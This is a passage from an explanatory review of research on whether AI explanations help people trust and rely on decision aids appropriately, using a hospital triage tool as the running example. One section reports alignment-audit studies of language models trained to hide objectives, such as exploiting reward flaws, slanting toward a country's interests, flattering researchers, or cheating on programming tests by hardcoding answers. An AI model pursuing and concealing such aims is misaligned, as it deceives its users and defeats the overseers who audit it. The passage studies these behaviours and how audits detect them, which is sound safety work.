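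Inferring a system's ability from an explanation also requires the explanation to be faithful. "Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one case, so the important features were known. LIME found more than 90% of them. Nobody can run this check directly on a model whose important features are unknown, which is the kind people most need explained.

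### What users infer about good will

Explanations also change what people believe about a system's benevolence and integrity, whether or not they are good evidence of either. In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) built an online agent that recommends products to suit a shopper's needs, and tested three types of explanation in a laboratory. "How" explanations describe the reasoning behind a recommendation. "Why" explanations give the purpose of the agent's actions, such as asking about the shopper's budget. Trade-off explanations help the shopper weigh one feature against another or against the price.

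Using "how" explanations strengthened belief in the agent's competence and benevolence, using "why" explanations strengthened belief in its benevolence, and using trade-off explanations strengthened belief in its integrity. Wang's thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents* (2005), reports the same pattern, with "guidance" as the third type.

These results concern perceived trustworthiness. Shoppers have some reason to see integrity in an agent that points out what a better camera will cost, since a dishonest seller might prefer not to mention the price. But an agent that secretly ranked cameras by commission could give the same explanation and the same friendly reason for asking about the budget. To find out whether shoppers can detect goodwill, an experimenter would have to compare their beliefs about an agent that serves them with their beliefs about one that doesn't.

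*Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (2016), a later experiment by the same researchers, suggests that people take openness as a sign of character. How good users thought the advice was, how much effort the agent took to use, and how restrictive it seemed affected only their belief in its competence. Perceived transparency affected all three beliefs, though users may perceive an agent as transparent when it isn't.

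Users' ratings of an agent's benevolence can depend on their own results. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people who did better in a task they shared with an agent tended to rate it as more benevolent, all else being equal, possibly because they mistook their own good mood for information about the agent. A nurse might similarly think better of a triage vendor's motives after a shift that went well.

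People do not always generalise so freely from what an interface shows them. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, but also tagged its topic and checked facts for others. About half of each group also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis" that briefly explained the outputs.

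Users thought the version with three functions could do more things. After a statistical correction for the number of tests, neither that version nor the explanation panel had a reliable effect on how intelligent, able, principled or well-meaning the assistant seemed. The panel's estimated effect on perceived benevolence was positive, in line with the shopping experiment, but too uncertain to pass the corrected test. About a quarter of the people who had the panel later reported that the assistant had given no explanation, so they may not have detected the cue.

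The results may differ from those of the shopping experiment because of the setting. Shoppers received advice about their own needs, whereas the Reddit users looked once at a fixed analysis of a stranger's post. A brief rationale for such an analysis gives readers little reason to change their opinion of anyone's motives.

Mao and colleagues also found that users who thought the assistant was more like a person rated it as more benevolent, but not as more able or principled, when the analysis controlled for how intelligent they thought it was. This is only a correlation between answers to one questionnaire. But if seeming like a person does make people expect good will, it can mislead them about an assistant built to serve advertisers.

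### Explanations that profess integrity

Some researchers have tried to express integrity in the explanation itself. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, asked 160 people to estimate the calories in photographs of food with help from an AI assistant. Each person completed 15 rounds with one of four kinds of explanation:

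- **Baseline:** the source of the data, the calorie total and the answer.
- **Honesty:** a statement that honesty is important, followed by how sure the assistant was and why.
- **Transparency:** a statement that transparency is important, followed by how the assistant reached its answer, with pictures of similar dishes.
- **Fairness:** a statement that it is important to be fair and unbiased, followed by possible biases. For example, the people who had labelled an Indian curry were all from Western countries, and none was a chef.

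In each round, participants chose one of four calorie counts, saw the assistant's choice and explanation, and ticked a box if they believed the assistant could do better than they could. They then decided whose answer to submit, gaining ten points if it was right and losing ten if it was wrong. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when the participant correctly judged who was the better estimator and submitted that estimator's answer. If both did equally well, trust counted as appropriate when the participant's choice matched their belief.

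| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Chose the better answer (or an equal one) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 77.0% |

The second column gives the published result, in which only the fairness explanations made a statistically significant difference. The third also counts rounds in which participants chose well but against their stated belief, for instance by submitting their own answer after ticking the box for the assistant. It measures reliance alone, and on this measure the fairness explanations improved on the baseline by only 2.5 percentage points. Most of their benefit was therefore that people's choices matched their stated beliefs more often. That has some value, but less than choosing the right answer more often.

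The honesty explanations raised trust without making it more appropriate. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and then adjusted a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100. In the researchers' statistical model, honesty explanations raised the reading by about 8 points over the baseline when the assistant had just been wrong, but only by about 3 when it had been right, so trust became less sensitive to errors. One participant explained that the assistant talked mostly about being honest and seemed honest.

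Although the explanations were about integrity, Mehrotra and colleagues scored trustworthiness by whose estimate was closer to the truth, which measures ability. All four versions also used the same image classifier, so there was no difference in integrity for participants to detect. The fairness explanations may have worked because they contained useful facts about ability. Learning that no chef had labelled the curry gives people a reason to doubt an estimate of its calories, whereas any system can display a sentence about the importance of honesty. The fairness explanations were also more than twice as long as the baseline ones, which may have made people think harder.

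### Why a feature attribution says little about motives

Suppose two vendors train triage tools on the same records to predict which patients will need critical care. One wants to find the sickest patients. The other receives a fee for every critical-care admission and hopes its tool will lead to more of them. If both end up with the same model, the feature attributions will be identical for every patient, and a nurse could not use them to work out which vendor she was dealing with.

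An attribution can still give grounds for suspicion. If private insurance made a patient's level more urgent, the process would be unacceptable. But the attribution would be the same whether the vendor wanted this out of greed or carelessly overlooked the fact that insured patients in its records had received more critical care. A greedy vendor that expected scrutiny could also remove insurance from the inputs and keep postcode, which would have much of the same effect but look less suspicious.

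Information about the vendor's choices is more direct evidence of its motives. The training objective is what developers train a system to predict or achieve, and choosing hospital income instead of medical need would be hard to explain as an accident. Conflicts of interest matter because they show who gains from a particular result. The study of the real triage tool has some authors who work for Danaher, which gives readers a reason to examine its methods more closely, though not to assume that its results are wrong.

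A stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, but it gives other people something to test. If the vendor promises to rank patients by medical need alone, an auditor can submit 1,000 pairs of records that differ only in whether the patient is insured. If the tool gives the insured patient the more urgent level in 90 pairs and the less urgent one in 2, it isn't ranking by need alone, whatever reasons it displays. Correcting the tool and telling past customers would then count in favour of the vendor's integrity, while disputing the auditor's right to publish would count against it.

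### What auditors can learn about a model's hidden aims

Questions about intentions can concern a language model as well as its developers. Training can give a model a tendency its developers never chose, such as exploiting flaws in how they score its answers, so well-meaning developers may release a model that works against its users. An alignment audit is a search for such hidden or unintended behaviour in a model.

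Researchers test audit methods in games in which they train a model to pursue and conceal an objective, then ask people who do not know the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, can help. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in the company's earlier experiments, these tools helped by leading the auditor back to the training data that had caused the problem. An outside auditor may not have that data, and in a real case the problem may not come from any particular data.

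*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing in words a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces while processing text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

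Anthropic tested the method on a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 in which one hidden motivation drove dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the method identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the method, the auditor succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic has since used the method in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them.

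These descriptions are explanations too, and they can be wrong. Anthropic reports that they sometimes mention details that aren't in the model's text. An auditor can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a false claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. A patient or nurse who saw only one description would not have these checks.

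The best way to uncover a model's hidden behaviour is sometimes to study its outputs rather than its internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internal workings. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

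Interpretability tools helped with some models and not others. For the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. These models often confessed to faults they did not have, so their confessions were weak evidence of real faults and the agent wasted time on false leads.

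Even accurate evidence did not always help. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. An interpretability tool revealed a relevant clue, internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent did not use it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Because the researchers had implanted all these behaviours through narrow training, they warn that aims that arise more gradually may be harder to find.

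Audits are therefore more convincing when they find a problem than when they don't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that an audit detects 15% of these and never flags a model without one. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 still have a hidden aim, so passing lowers the probability that a model has one only from 10% to about 8.6%. If the audit detected 58%, passing would lower it to about 4.5%. A hospital told by a vendor that a model "passed an independent audit" needs to know how often that kind of audit finds a problem when there is one.

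## Do explanations help people rely on decision aids at the right times?

A nurse has a minute or two to decide whether to accept each recommendation, while an auditor may study one model for weeks. Experiments with classifiers and similar aids suggest that explanations usually do little to help people tell right advice from wrong, and often lead them to accept more of both. Explanations improve decisions slightly on average, but part of that improvement comes from weaker studies. A few experiments found clearer benefits, but these are easy to confuse with persuasion, because trust, acceptance and even accuracy can rise without people getting better at judging advice.

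### More acceptance without better decisions

Suppose the triage tool recommends the right level for 80 of 100 patients. For each patient, a nurse either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and assesses the patient afresh. These fresh assessments are right 70% of the time and sometimes match the tool's recommendation. The plain and annotated versions of the tool make the same recommendations, but nurses respond to them differently.

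| Per 100 patients | Plain tool | Annotated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Patients assessed afresh | 26 | 8 |
| Fresh assessments that are right | 18.2 | 5.6 |
| Patients given the right level | 82.2 | 81.6 |

Giving reasons raises the number of recommendations nurses accept from 74 to 92, but slightly fewer patients get the right level. Of the 18 extra recommendations accepted, 12 are right (67%), whereas the nurses would have got 70% of those patients right by themselves. The vendor could still truthfully say that reasons made nurses much more willing to use the tool.

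The nurses are also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they use the annotated tool. With the plain tool they accept 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. With the annotated tool they accept 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. Nurses who could always tell the difference would accept the 80 right recommendations and reassess the other 20 patients, and 94 patients would get the right level.

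Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how good the nurses are without the tool. If their own assessments were right only half the time, the same change in acceptance would raise the total from 77 to 80. They would be no better at spotting wrong recommendations, but they would gain by deferring more often to a tool that is more accurate than they are. If their own assessments were right two-thirds of the time, the total would stay the same.

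Something similar seems to have happened in Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that the AI system was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%. Almost anything that made people accept more of the system's advice would therefore have improved their decisions. Explanations did improve decisions, but people accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

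### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found three approaches.

Researchers have traditionally measured reliance by comparing people's final decisions with the aid's advice. They count accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. But people may agree with an aid without having relied on it. If a nurse would have put a patient at level 4 anyway, and the tool wrongly recommends level 4, this method counts the nurse's agreement as overreliance even though the tool didn't affect the decision.

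Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way around this. People answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. The researcher then looks only at cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and calculates two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often the person switched to the advice.
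- **Relative self-reliance:** when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often the person kept their answer.

Suppose a nurse's first assessment is wrong and the tool is right for 20 patients, and the reverse is true for 10 others. She switches to the tool's answer for 12 of the 20 (60%) and keeps her own for 7 of the 10 (70%). When the tool shows its reasons, she switches for 16 of the 20 (80%) but keeps her own answer for only 4 of the 10 (40%). She now gets 20 of the 30 patients right instead of 19. A study that reported only accuracy would show a small improvement, but the two rates show that she mainly defers to the tool more often. If one rate rises and the other doesn't fall, the reasons have clearly helped her tell when the tool is right.

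The third approach, from Cabitza and colleagues, classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer to assess whether the technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or detrimental. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used this one. Many also reported how often people agreed with the aid or switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether agreeing was wise. Most added questionnaires about trust or confidence, which are even less informative about that.

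These methods have limits. Twenty of the 22 experiments used crowd workers or other novices, and about a third used a simulated AI system. Asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice may also change the behaviour under study, because committing to an answer first tends to reduce overreliance. A nurse who normally sees the tool's level as soon as she opens a patient's record may rely on it more than she would in such an experiment.

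### What explanations do to trust

Early experiments on trust, which predate most current explanation methods, had mixed results. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to use an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. Explaining its possible errors increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust. Disclosing a weakness therefore may not make people more careful, since explaining why an aid fails can also make its failures seem excusable.

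An explanation may not need any content to affect trust. Psychologists had found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested whether this applies to software. In the study, 30 people used a nutrition recommender that gave real explanations, explanations that conveyed no information, or no explanations. People trusted the system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could not have detected a modest difference, so the result is suggestive at best.

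Explanations can also mislead people about a serious fault. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. Their explanations matched its outputs closely but replaced race and gender with more acceptable features correlated with them. People with legal training were more willing to trust the classifier after seeing these explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites the work as evidence that plausible but incorrect rationales can manipulate trust.

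Other early studies found that explanations did not increase trust, or reduced it. Kizilcec's 2016 paper *How Much Information?* studied students whose peers marked their coursework before an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but an explanation of the adjustment prevented this. Giving them more information, including the original marks, reduced the benefit. For students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information did not affect trust.

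In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues varied a classifier's accuracy and how truthfully its explanations described it. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. Truthful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier. This is more encouraging than Lakkaraju and Bastani's result, possibly because the classifiers had different kinds of faults. People can notice that a classifier keeps giving wrong answers, but they cannot see that it uses race if the explanation leaves race out.

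A later synthesis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a weak positive average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The results behind the average also vary widely. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on the spread they report, the true correlation in a new setting would probably fall between about zero and nearly 0.4. The studies covered subjects as different as data governance and interface design, and most measured trust with questionnaires, some of which may count understanding a system as part of trusting it. Even a consistent correlation wouldn't show that explanations caused the trust.

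Atf and Lewis measure how trust varies with explainability, not whether that trust matches how reliable the aid is. Even a perfect estimate of this correlation would therefore not show whether explanations are useful. A strong positive correlation across aids of mixed quality would even be worrying, since it would mean that explanations raised trust in the bad ones too.

### Do people get better at telling right from wrong?

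Zhang and colleagues tested calibration more directly. They asked people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, saw information from an AI system, and then chose between their prediction and the system's. Each correct answer earned five cents and each wrong one cost two. The system was right in 75% of cases, while participants alone were right in about 65%.

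In the first experiment, with 72 people, some participants saw the system's confidence in each prediction. They relied on the system more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see its confidence relied on it about equally at every level. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, but they measured how often people used the system's answer, so the result shows better-calibrated reliance.

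Better calibration did not make the final decisions more accurate. Cases that were difficult for the system were also difficult for people, so when they rejected a doubtful prediction, they had no better answer. When the system's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already. Similarly, a nurse may know exactly which of the triage tool's recommendations to doubt but still not know the right triage level for those patients.

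The second experiment replaced confidence scores with a bar chart of feature attributions. Participants who saw the chart relied on the system about as often at every level of its confidence, much like those who saw neither the scores nor the chart, and their final decisions were no more accurate. If the bars looked more balanced when the system was unsure, this did not noticeably make participants more careful. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

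Explanations also helped little in larger experiments from the same period. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their users, so that accepting more advice would not automatically improve the results. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI system's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve joint performance compared with showing only the answer and a confidence score.

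Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also from 2021. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Understanding a model and knowing when it is wrong are therefore separate skills that should be tested separately.

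*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review, concluded that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance and had sometimes made reliance less appropriate, though some studies had found benefits. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature-based explanations, example-based explanations, and a combination of the two. None improved any form of reliance over advice without explanations.

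Recent experiments mostly find that explanations don't help people rely on decision aids at the right times. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people an AI system's answer in one stage and an explanation in the next. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but their confidence in their decisions rose significantly. Participants knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time, so they could have done far better by accepting every answer. They relied on the system too little, and the explanations did not correct this.

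Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations improved decisions. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI system that combined photographs with written specifications. People who got explanations accepted correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% compared with 40.0%, but this difference could be due to chance.

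The system was right in 75% of cases, so these figures imply that people made the appropriate choice about 65.4% of the time with explanations and 62.4% without. The improvement came entirely from accepting more correct advice. That is a real gain, but these participants would have made the appropriate choice 75% of the time by accepting all the advice, so anything that made them accept more of it could have helped. The result does not show that explanations would help people who already accept too much.

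The same experiment tested a cue that was designed to be uninformative. Some participants saw the separate judgements that the system had based on the photographs and on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether these two judgements agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right, yet it made people more likely to follow it. Disagreement did not change their decisions. The participants' assumption was understandable, because agreement between two sources might well be informative in ordinary use, and they had no way of finding out that it was uninformative here.

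Explanations did help in some studies. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, as Mishra and colleagues summarise it, explanations that highlighted important features made people more likely to adopt right advice without making them less likely to override wrong advice. Measured by these two rates, people got better at discriminating between right and wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* also reports that, in cooperative question answering, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

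Explanations can also make people more sceptical. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with advice from an AI system, either alone or with explanations and confidence scores. This information made them better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but worse at adopting right advice when their own answer was wrong. Whether that helps depends on which mistake is more common and which does more harm. A hospital might accept some unnecessary reassessments to catch a few dangerous errors. The experiment tested explanations and scores together, so we can't attribute the result to the explanations alone.

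### Opposing effects in the same experiment

An explanation could help people examine advice but also make them less inclined to do so. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in an experiment with 200 people. Each participant judged whether twelve cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. About half also saw feature attributions. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback.

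After the task, participants answered questions about how transparent and competent the system seemed and how responsible they held it for the decisions. The researchers then estimated how these perceptions related to the number of times a participant gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Negative numbers in the table mean fewer such mistakes.

| Route from perceived transparency to giving up right answers | Estimate |
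|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility attributed to the system | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who think a system equally competent and equally responsible for the outcome, those who find it more transparent seem better at resisting its errors. But people who find a system transparent also tend to think it more competent and hold it more responsible, and both beliefs are associated with accepting wrong advice. Together, these two indirect effects outweigh the direct benefit. For right advice that could have corrected a mistake, the overall effect was positive, but the researchers found no significant direct or indirect effect.

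The theory is plausible. A nurse who reads three sensible reasons may conclude that the tool is reliable, and may feel that a wrong level would be more the tool's fault than hers. But the experiment supports the theory less firmly than the table suggests. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, whereas the table starts from how transparent people *said* the system was. The direct benefit is therefore linked to perceived transparency rather than to the explanations themselves, which raised perceived transparency only modestly (an estimate of 0.192).

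The simple comparison between the two groups is less striking. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, and with 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. The correlation between receiving explanations and correcting mistakes was 0.039. On average, participants gave up a right answer about once in the twelve tasks and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times, so advice from a system no better than a coin toss did them more harm than good. It is uncertain how much the explanations added to that harm.

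The separation into routes is also fragile. Perceived transparency and trust in the system's competence correlated strongly (0.77). People who found the system more transparent abandoned slightly more correct answers, and the benefit of transparency appears only when the analysis holds their trust and their views on responsibility constant. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the system's advice might have described it as competent and responsible to justify doing so. In that case, the behaviour would have caused the belief. An experimenter could test the responsibility route more directly by telling a random half of participants that they would have to defend their decisions in person.

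### Do decisions improve on average?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) analysed 106 experiments together, which reduces the influence of any one task or interface. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, since a team can improve on the person and still fall short of the system. The nurses in the worked example meet it with both versions of the tool, because the tool alone would have put only 80 patients at the right level.

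Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks to isolate how explanations affect the share of correct decisions. He expressed each difference in standard deviations, which describe how much scores typically vary between people, so that he could compare results across tasks.

| Comparison | Average gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
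|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

Most of the gain from explained advice over no help comes from the advice itself, so a study that compared only those two conditions would make explanations look more valuable than they are. Compared with advice alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points if people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The effect of explanations was statistically significant across all the studies, but not in those with a low risk of bias, nor after Haag excluded those with a high risk.

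An earlier version of this analysis, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), also found an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations, from about half as many papers. The later analysis, published two years afterward, mainly made the estimate more precise, putting the average gain between 0.01 and 0.16. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely for the kinds of tasks and explanations researchers have tested.

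Feature attributions produced an average gain of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag also found that a few unusual results accounted for much of the variation between studies. When he removed five of them, the average hardly changed and the remaining results agreed fairly well. A vendor that expects its explanations to do much better than average would therefore need evidence from its own users.

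The small average does not prove that explanations do nothing, for two reasons. Some of the studies gave the comparison group a confidence score, which may have left less for explanations to add. Haag also measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when behaviour changes a lot. In the worked example, accuracy moved by only 0.6 points although the nurses accepted 18 more recommendations. An average near zero could mean that everyone ignores the explanations, or that the explanations correct some mistakes and cause about as many others.

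If nurses ignore the reasons, the hospital has wasted some money and screen space. If the reasons change many decisions, some patients benefit and others suffer, and the mistakes may differ in severity. Assigning a sprained ankle to level 3 and assigning a heart attack to level 4 each count as one wrong answer. To find out which is happening, the hospital would have to count separately how often nurses accept right and wrong recommendations, with and without reasons, and check how much harm the wrong ones cause.

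## Do explanations from language models inform their readers or only persuade them?

They can do either. When a language model produces an argument for its own answer, readers become more willing to accept the answer, often whether or not it is right. Readers tend to judge the answer better when they also get something that helps them check it, such as a source, an opposing argument or a visible contradiction. The steps a model displays as its reasoning can help readers find mistakes, but these steps often leave out what determined the answer.

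A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely text, whereas a feature attribution comes from a fixed procedure that someone applies to a classifier. Suppose a hospital replaces the annotated triage tool with a language model that recommends a level and adds a paragraph of reasons. If someone asks why it put a patient at level 4, the model might cite her steady pulse and mild pain. If someone asks it to defend level 2 for the same patient, it could write an equally polished paragraph about her age and the chance of a silent heart attack. Because the model can write a good paragraph as easily for the wrong level as for the right one, the polish of the paragraph is not evidence that the level is right.

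Training may add to the problem. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people may rate an explanation highly because it satisfies them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suggest that this is one reason explanations written after the fact persuade so well, though their experiment did not test it.

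### Raising confidence and telling right from wrong

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They report that people who saw the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

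The probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did, but its usual explanations did not convey this uncertainty. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's confidence was low, readers' estimates improved.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help, and measured the separate effects of explanations, sources, and contradictions within explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

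A contradiction in an explanation is useful because a reader can notice it without knowing the subject. If a triage model writes that a patient has no fever and later cites her high temperature, the nurse knows something is wrong before examining the patient. But developers could train a model to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate, and readers would then lose one of their few warnings.

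Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on people who could follow an argument but usually could not check the answer for themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

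- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before it answers
- the answer with a summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, written afterwards to defend it
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which argued for and against it

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
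|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people with reasoning traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as with two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations came closest to pure persuasion because they raised acceptance of wrong answers too, though they raised acceptance of right answers more. These figures support a different reading from that of Palod and colleagues, who conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong.

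None of these differences is reliable. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone could easily widen the gap from 6 points to 21. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that displayed reasoning only persuades than for any ranking of the formats.

The best format also depends on how often the model is wrong. Readers of traces and readers of two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the second group accepted fewer wrong ones, which matters if a wrong answer could injure someone. If the model were right 90% of the time and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, readers of traces would judge 721 of 1,000 answers correctly. Readers of two-sided explanations would judge only 662 correctly, because they would reject more right answers. Someone who accepted everything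 would be correct 900 times. Readers would probably accept more answers if they knew the model's record, but including an argument against every answer is still a disadvantage when most answers are right.

In the same experiment, people judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could therefore end up favouring the ones that make readers less critical.

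### Sources and the evidence behind an answer

Sources could help because they let a reader check an answer against something the model did not write. But many readers never open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues had selected accurate, high-quality sources. The mere presence of a respectable link may explain part of the sources' effect, and a link can be present whatever the linked page contains. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

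Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach by putting it on the same screen as the answer. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were right. Participants could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

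| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in reliance or trust. All of them relied on correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones, so they told the two apart fairly well, and explanations did not change this. Almost everyone opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants cited the evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions.

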